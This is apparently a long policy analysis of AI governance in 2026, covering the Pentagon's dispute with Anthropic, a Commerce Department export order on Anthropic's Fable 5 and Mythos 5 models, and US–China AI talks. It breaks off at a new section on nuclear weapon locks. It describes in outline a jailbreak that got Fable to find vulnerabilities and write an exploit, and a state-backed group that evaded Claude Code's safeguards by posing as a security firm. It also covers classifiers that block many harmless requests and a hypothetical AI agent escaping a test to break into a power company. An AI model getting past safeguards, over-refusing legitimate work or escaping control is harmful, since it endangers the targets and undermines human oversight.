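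A company can also train the limit into the model so that it refuses wherever it runs. This requires no monitoring, but it is imprecise because refusals depend mostly on what a request looks like. A question about a dangerous virus can come from a disease control agency or a terrorist, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found some of its own questions blocked. Vaynman and Volpe's problem of distinguishing military from civilian uses arises again within a single conversation. The Washington majority also treated trained restrictions as evidence against Anthropic, so a company that makes its limits enforceable gives the Pentagon more reason to exclude it.

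Such limits do little to reassure a rival government. One of Anthropic's two remaining bans protected only Americans, and its policy allowed offensive cyber operations against foreign targets. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have mattered to Beijing, but China could not have verified it when even Anthropic could not. There is little public evidence of how Beijing read the dispute. *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported the April decision without drawing a lesson from it.

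If Chinese officials applied the Pentagon's test for Chinese companies, "close formal or informal association" with the armed forces, to American AI companies, they could list every laboratory that took a $200 million agreement. They could also point out that Washington threatened to compel a company that refused military work, which is what American officials warn that Chinese law allows. But Anthropic refused, sued, won in one court and is still selling Claude. The episode therefore also differs from military-civil fusion as American officials describe it, in which companies have no real choice.

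### Separate military models

If the Pentagon had its own model, no company's usage policy would bind it. Claude Gov is a partial step towards the separate models that the 2025 paper on technically informed regulation proposed. It had looser limits than the commercial Claude, and outside the contract negotiations, Anthropic heard only praise from government customers for the model's performance. So a military version can solve the problem of a model refusing legitimate military work, but Claude Gov did not solve the problem of trust, because Anthropic still trained it.

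A fully separate military model would need its own developers, data and computing power. The Pentagon could then set every restriction itself and keep the weights, and civilian developers would have no military version to dispute. But it would lose much of what makes commercial AI attractive to an army, because civilian customers pay for most of the research. The Pentagon's $200 million agreements are small compared with what frontier laboratories spend. A separate model would probably fall behind unless its builders kept borrowing methods and people from commercial laboratories, which is a form of spillover.

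Separate models might still make some safety work easier. A government could let foreign experts examine how a civilian model was tested without exposing the military one. But the experts would have to believe that the two models were really different, and a military model adapted from a civilian one would share many of its weaknesses.

### When a data centre becomes a target

Military use of commercial models can also expose civilian infrastructure to attack. The armed forces reach some of these models through commercial cloud companies, whose data centers may also serve banks, hospitals and shops. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows an attacker to target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United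 States has not ratified the protocol but uses nearly the same test.

A data centre that runs a headquarters' targeting software could meet the first part through its use, even if most of its customers are civilians. Whether it meets the second part depends on how the software is set up. If the headquarters can switch to a data centre in another country within seconds, destroying one building may gain the attacker very little. A data centre that only trained a model the army later copied is a more doubtful target, because the copy would keep working after the building was destroyed.

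Even when a data centre passes both parts of the test, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Deaths among the building's staff clearly count. Under a widely held view, foreseeable deaths at a hospital that loses its records or power controls also count. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data or interrupted services count as harm on their own. An attacker usually cannot see from outside which servers do military work. A cloud company that keeps military customers in separate buildings makes the rest of its property easier to recognise as civilian, but also helps an enemy identify which buildings to attack.

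## The June 2026 order to cut foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreigners from using its two newest AI models. One of them, Fable 5, had been on sale to the public for three days. Since 2022, Commerce had restricted the chips that companies use to train models, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), points out that the department had never enforced export law against the use of a model.

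### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

That skill is dual use, since defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. But defenders need more time, because a patch protects only the computers that install it, and an attacker can get in through a single computer that hasn't. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for companies that find and fix flaws in important software. Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time of the order, according to Foreign Policy In Focus.

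In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, against about 30 companies and government bodies. The tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and the group broke into a small number of the targets. The group got past the tool's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

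Fable was the version for everyone else. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Blocked requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Because classifiers can't reliably tell who is asking or why, Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

A made-up example shows how many harmless requests this can block. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier stops 99 per cent of attackers' requests and 1 per cent of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 from attackers and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless, even though it classifies 99 per cent of all requests correctly.

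### The order and what prompted it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any "foreign person" use either model, "wherever located", and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not say what the danger was. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that night it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

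The order was triggered by a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so the warning is hard to dismiss as an attempt to hurt a competitor, although Amazon also develops its own models.

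The two sides disagreed about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

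Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even its small Haiku 4.5 model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could check it because most of these models were sold to the public.

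The tests show that Amazon got only ordinary results from Fable, but they don't rule out that the same technique could get something worse. The blogger thezvi proposed a better test in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Researchers would take unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not, and see whether the jailbreak let Fable do the same.

### Is using a model an export?

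Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but none as broad as this one.

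Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence work by a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered all foreigners, not just those from the listed countries. Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence use he feared, and nothing in the regulation obviously justifies barring civilians from countries such as Canada.

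It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. A company that emails controlled technical drawings to France exports them. If it shows them to a French engineer in California, the law treats that as a "deemed export" to France. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. BIS had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The House apparently thought the law had a gap, since it had passed Lawler's remote access bill in January.

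Commerce could argue that access gives the model away indirectly through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can laboriously work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs.

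Rozenshtein suggested another justification. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so working attack code written by a model might qualify. That would justify blocking particular answers, which the classifiers are already meant to block. To justify barring every foreigner from every answer, the government would also have to show that the classifiers didn't work.

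Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The order first hurt cybersecurity defenders. On 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to withdraw it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Allied governments and companies lost a tool they had been using to protect their systems, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, also lost access.

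On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. He also allowed their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, to use it, so access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials complained that they now depended on decisions made in Washington. It also reported that American officials worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. That concern is a more conventional reason for an export control than the jailbreak, and it called for a check on one customer.

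Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often. Mythos took longer to return, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners.

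### A power without a standard

A government that learns a popular product may help people break into banks can't wait months for a new rule. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) argues on the government's behalf that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. Anthropic accepts part of the government's case. Days before the letter, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism.

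No law set up such a process. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary security review of up to 30 days for new frontier models and ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, his officials wanted to stop a model already on sale, and export law was the legal means available to them.

Rozenshtein called the result a "standardless export letter". Without a standard, Anthropic could not know how good its safeguards had to be, and OpenAI could not know whether GPT-5.5 would be next. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what would make him lift the order, who would decide, and whether officials had tested other companies' models in the same way.

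The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected that Commerce had acted against one firm although the technique also worked on GPT-5.5. The UK institute had tested both companies' models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and an earlier version of Mythos did so more often. Anthropic therefore had a lead, but in June foreigners could still pay to use an OpenAI model that was fairly good at hacking. Unlike the third country in the earlier worked example, OpenAI was under the Commerce Department's authority.

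Commerce's choice of target looks worse because Hegseth, whose department was in court against Anthropic, publicly welcomed the order. But there is no public evidence that the two departments coordinated, and Amazon's report gives a simpler explanation for the timing.

Other critics worried about losing foreign customers. R Street called the order an advertisement for countries to build their own AI. William Reinsch's CSIS column says strict controls on encryption, night vision equipment and communications satellites, like those on the 1990s computers, led buyers to get these products elsewhere. He thinks controlling too little is also dangerous, and that no technical fix to a model will be permanent.

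Eighteen days is too short to show whether customers will leave, and those who need the most capable models have few alternatives. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that Europe would become more dependent than it is now if it turned to Chinese AI. Companies can protect themselves against another shutdown by keeping a downloaded model in reserve, which would probably be weaker but could not be switched off by anyone else.

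### Encryption and intrusion software

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could easily export only weakened versions, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one such key in about eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers. The weak versions left American companies' foreign customers less secure, while people who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway.

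Federal investigators investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his email encryption program spread abroad over the internet. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which export rules did not cover, and people abroad scanned the pages to rebuild the program. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions rules to the looser Commerce Department rules, and in 2000 it dropped most of the remaining limits.

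The attempt to control intrusion software failed for a different reason. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control programs that break into computers, mainly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. Their definition also covered the tools of penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems and report the weak points. Commerce proposed an American version in 2015 but withdrew it after security researchers objected. A narrower rule with exceptions for defensive work took effect in 2022.

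Foreign Policy In Focus uses both precedents to argue that export controls on AI models will not work, because a trained model is a file that anyone can send across a border in seconds. That is true of a model's weights, but Fable's customers never had the weights. Anthropic cut off all of them within hours, which nobody could have done to users of Zimmermann's program.

| | Can the seller see how people use it? | Can the seller withdraw it? | How it escapes control |
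|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption program | No | No | Copying |
| Intrusion software | Rarely | Sometimes, by ending updates | Copying, resale |
| Downloaded model weights | No | No | Copying |
| Hosted model | Yes, if it keeps records | Yes | Distillation, stolen weights, Americans passing on answers |

So the encryption precedent applies much less to Fable than to open-weight models. The precedent's lesson about alternatives still holds, because foreigners could turn to Kimi in 2026, just as they could write their own strong encryption in the 1990s.

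The intrusion software precedent also applies to hosted models, because a penetration tester and a thief can send the same request. But the seller of a hosted model has more chances to tell them apart. An exporter of hacking tools had to decide once whether to sell to a customer, whereas Anthropic can judge each request, keep records and change its classifiers the next day. Anthropic needed these abilities to catch the Chinese group in 2025, whose members had lied about who they were and would have lied on an export form. The drawback is that a private company decides, millions of times a day, which work counts as defence.

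### After the order

OpenAI avoided a similar order by agreeing in advance to a limited release. On 26 June, at officials' request, it previewed GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government. Chicago Policy Review expects Washington to go further and let close allies use better models than other countries can. That would resemble the tiers of countries in the 1990s computer export rules, except that the government could move a country to a lower tier overnight.

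Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to supply computing power for official research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, scored on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
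- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

According to Anthropic, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first two. A scale like this could supply the standard that critics found missing, but it is voluntary, and the companies writing it make the products it would rate.

In November 2026, Commerce abolished most of the unenforced diffusion rule, including the only export category written for model weights, Morrison Foerster noted. The Biden administration had created the category for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training them took more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The limit would therefore have loosened as open models improved, much as the 1990s limits on computers rose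 as ordinary processors got faster.

Export law fits a model's weights better than its other parts, because someone who receives the weights has the whole technology. American export rules now have no category for weights, but the Commerce Department can still send another company an "is informed" letter like the one it sent Anthropic, since that requires no category. No court has decided whether a foreigner who types a question into an American model has received an export.

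## US and Chinese talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable and Mythos in June 2026, American and Chinese officials were expected to start talks soon on how to handle such models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said after the Beijing summit in May that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. AI came up when the two countries' trade negotiators met in New York, but that was in late September.

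Since 2024 the US and Chinese governments have tried to discuss AI accidents and misuse in a separate forum while competing in most other areas. After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, or readout. A promise that appears in both readouts is more reliable than one that appears in only one, so the table lists the two kinds separately.

| Meeting | Who led | In both governments' accounts | In one account only |
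|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese Foreign Ministry | Constructive talks, no agreement | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Talks on AI to follow | US: the aim is to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
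| New York, September 2026 | Bessent; Vice Premier He Lifeng | The two sides discussed AI | US: a proposal for incident alerts; chip controls excluded |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | US: both sides will call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Some form of human control over AI | US: humans must take part in major military decisions |

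### Geneva and Lima, 2024

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

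In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the talks' drift into politics and trade to a mismatch between the delegations. They describe an American team of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries.

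Geopolitechs suggests a deeper reason was that Beijing saw the meeting as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. If so, sending more Chinese engineers would not have kept chips out of the conversation, because American chip controls were among the things straining the relationship.

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The leaders of the two countries had never before said formally that AI should not order a nuclear strike by itself. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, because neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already favoured.

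That probably explains why the statement was possible without inspections. It also cost companies no sales, because there is no civilian market for nuclear launch decisions. But it leaves many risks unaddressed. For example, a president who orders a strike because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles is still formally in control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed detailed rules for assessing such risks, and wants Britain, France and Russia to join the commitment. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems is unrealistic.

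### The gap and the Beijing summit

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in restarting the talks, and chip controls dominated the two sides' exchanges about AI. Some prominent Chinese figures wanted the talks to resume. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for official talks at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich a month later.

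MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public. Anthropic let some institutions use the model for defence, but none were Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks and power companies therefore could not use Mythos to find their flaws before attackers with similar tools could.

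Trump went to Beijing five weeks later. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The White House had not formally announced it by then, but Trump and Bessent had both discussed it on television. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were possible but hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent, by contrast, listed the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning groups such as criminals and terrorists.

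The Chinese announcement did not describe what the talks would cover. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) quotes Bessent as promising to "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then spread them around the world. On the same day, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defined alone. She favoured talks between equals on cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and nuclear command, and wanted poorer countries to have a say.

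### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Each brought his country's trade negotiator, Jamieson Greer for the United States and Li Chenggang for China. The Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent presented this as a line of communication, well short of a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

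The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. It confirms that the two sides discussed AI but does not mention the American proposal.

Xi arrived in Washington four days later. At first the summit appeared to have produced little on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, described it as ending without a formal AI agreement. Late that evening the White House released its list of results, which included a channel for AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Beijing did not comment immediately. By the next day both governments had confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

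China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House also described the dialogue and the channel. No other outcome of 2026 has as much support from both sides.

The governments differed on the forum's name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue, and the state news agency Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. The difference could matter because officials deciding whether a faulty commercial model counts as an incident need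 to know whether "super intelligence" covers today's AI.

Officials also need to know whom to call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. The Washington summit also promised faster work on a separate project, military crisis communications. If a Chinese military drone with a software fault flew at an American ship, it would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, and officials might lose time deciding which line to use.

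### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the next Trump-Xi meeting would advance this work, according to a Reuters report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

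Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department had filed its rule on rented chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting against fresh friction over chips. The understanding on military AI became public the following day, when Bessent described it to CNBC. As AsiaOne reported the interview, he put it in three ways:

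- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

These are very different promises. Warships have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because sailors cannot react in time. The first version, taken literally, would require both navies to change how they use these guns. The third would allow almost anything after the first order. For example, a general could start an attack and let drones choose every target, because a human would still have launched the operation.

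Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) gives a narrower account of the meeting. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. Elsewhere it says that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so it distinguishes between what Xi said and what both leaders accepted. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

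The understanding may still reflect something real. Both leaders have said publicly that people should control AI, and Xi had reason to agree with Trump on a point that required no concession from him. But it is weaker than the Lima statement, which the White House announced formally and which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, a decision very few people can make. Armies at war make thousands of smaller decisions every day, often with software. In February the Pentagon had refused to accept a ban on lethal autonomous warfare in its contract with Anthropic, and a remark in a television interview binds it less than that ban would have.

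Both governments had promised to hold the next exchange of their AI dialogue in November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The agreement followed 13 years of discussion and gives experts two years to draft a text. Governments have not yet decided whether the text will be legally binding.

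### Why the Treasury is in charge

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks in 2024. Tariff negotiators took the lead in 2026, most likely because Bessent and He were already meeting regularly about trade. The Treasury also had its own worries about AI. After Mythos exposed security flaws across the software industry, the Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they repaired theirs, according to Lawder. Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors fits a finance ministry's natural concern about criminals breaking into banks, which would hurt both countries.

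The Treasury does not control most of what Beijing wants. During the Beijing summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about it and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. By November his department had helped to write the rule on rented chips. Bessent is therefore offering Chinese officials help with AI accidents while his department works to limit China's computing power. Greer's exclusion keeps chips off the agenda, but the Chinese delegation still has them in mind.

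The arrangement also makes AI safety depend on the tariff truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the officials who would have to explain an AI accident to each other may no longer be on good terms. Work on trade is also further along than work on AI. The new Board of Trade, which negotiates tariff cuts, held its first session by video on 13 November and has an agricultural working group about to start, Ng reported. Ng also quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who thinks the two sides may prefer to build trust by starting with easier subjects such as farm goods.

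MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, open models and Chinese access to American models out of the safety talks, and pair senior officials with technical experts on both sides. Their case is sensible, but the talks so far offer some evidence against it. The 2024 forum was separate from trade and met only once. The 2026 version is being pursued alongside the trade talks, and the two governments have brought it up at three summits in seven months. The trade talks do not fully explain this, because Mythos had meanwhile given Washington a new reason to talk.

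The rented-chip rule was a small test of whether restrictions ruin safety talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, argues that they don't have to, and the Shenzhen meeting was friendly even though Commerce had filed the rule three days earlier. Xiao Qian had advised governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. That advice may still prove right, because Beijing can show displeasure by sending less senior officials or answering an alert slowly, and outsiders might never notice.

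### Insight and false alarms

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, thinks Washington should talk with China even if the talks produce no agreement. She said the talks give Americans "visibility into where China is going", and that without them Washington would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

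Chu's argument may persuade a sceptical Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to avoid the talks. If one side learns the other's weaknesses in order to exploit them, the exchange is zero-sum. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, raised a similar worry on the American side when he told Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Each government could protect itself by sending diplomats who have no sensitive knowledge, but the talks would then be useless. Engineers can compare some safety methods without revealing what their models can do, but not others.

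The case for preventing false alarms is better, because both sides gain from it. Xiao has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials find the intrusion and put the chance that it was an accident at 30 per cent. Washington then sends a message to say that it was. The officials believe Washington would send this message after nine in ten real accidents, but also after three in ten deliberate attacks, as a cover story. They should now put the chance of an accident at:

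(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 56 per cent

If they thought an attacker would send the message just as often, the chance that the intrusion was an accident would stay at 30 per cent. A warning that arrives before they have noticed the intrusion is much more convincing, because attackers seldom give themselves away. If Washington would send an early warning after nine in ten accidents but only one in twenty attacks, receiving one would raise the chance that the intrusion was an accident to about 89 per cent.

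These numbers are invented, but they show what the channel would need. Alerts have to be fast, and a government can pass on only what its companies have told it, so commercial laboratories would have to report their own failures promptly. The channel also needs a history of honest messages, which favours using it for minor incidents first. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends something similar, starting with "selective sharing" about incidents of concern, including ones already in the news.

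An alert channel is much less useful against deliberate attacks. If the Chinese state did back the hackers who used Anthropic's programming tool in 2025, it would have been unlikely to report its own operation. In the Shenzhen interview, Bessent's remedy for Chinese cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

### Criminals, terrorists and open models

The United States and China both have reason to pursue Bessent's goal of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, who could attack banks and power grids in either country. But almost all of China's models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note. Users can remove the developer's safeguards from an open model. Seriously pursuing Bessent's goal would therefore mean asking Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models, which is how they have won users around the world.

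Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety. Cai specifically mentioned open-source models when warning against using AI security to restrict civilian technology. The US administration's own AI plan of July 2025 also undermines the request by praising open models for their "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two sides work together on making open models safer, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem, without interfering in decisions to publish them.

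China could make an equally uncomfortable request, for its banks to have access to a tool like Mythos. If the aim is to stop criminals from exploiting software flaws, Chinese banks should be able to repair theirs too, especially since many flaws are in software that both countries use. Triolo calls giving Chinese institutions such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. China could reduce the danger from non-state actors by publishing less, and the United States could do so by sharing more, but neither government intends to.

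Less demanding measures remain. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the Americans planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. A Chinese developer could warn an American one about a criminal group's methods without closing its models, and the warning would protect customers in both countries. The Chinese developer would also have to justify the contact to its own government.

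### How much to expect

People who favour the talks disagree about how ambitious they should be. McGuire wants agreements that constrain China's AI development, in return for modest limits on American models. Triolo hopes the two governments will define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ask too much and want regular exchanges in which neither side trades concessions. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at Brookings that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, citing different views of the risks and a lack of the data such negotiations need.

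The modest version has the advantage that exchanges need no verification. If a Chinese laboratory learns a better way to test its models and uses it, Americans benefit whether or not anyone can prove that it did. But because nobody has to give anything up, exchanges will mostly encourage precautions that each side was already willing to take, as the Lima statement did.

Opponents can fairly say that two years of diplomacy have produced little beyond a nuclear statement, a channel without published procedures and a remark on television. They can add that China benefits from the meetings themselves. Beijing wanted the Geneva talks partly to steady the relationship, and a regular dialogue makes it look like one of two responsible AI powers. Xi has sounded more cautious than Trump, calling for AI to stay under human control while Trump played down its dangers. Washington loses little by talking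 so long as it gives nothing in return, and the November chip rule suggests that it does not feel obliged to hold back. Senators do not divide by party on the question, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were both open to talks when Semafor asked them in May.

In the same month Bessent said that there would be no such talks if China were leading in AI, and that Beijing wanted them because America was ahead. The lead has since shrunk. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 9 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in May and about 3 per cent behind in October. If Bessent is right about Beijing's motives, China will soon have less reason to take part. But as its models improve, China will also have more AI accidents to explain, and Washington will have more reason to want to talk.

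## Which safety knowledge rivals can share: nuclear weapon locks and AI

If American and Chinese officials start exchanging AI safety methods, they will have to decide what to explain, because a method that prevents accidents may also improve a weapon or a product. The United States faced the same problem in the early 1960s with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon.

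### Locks on nuclear weapons

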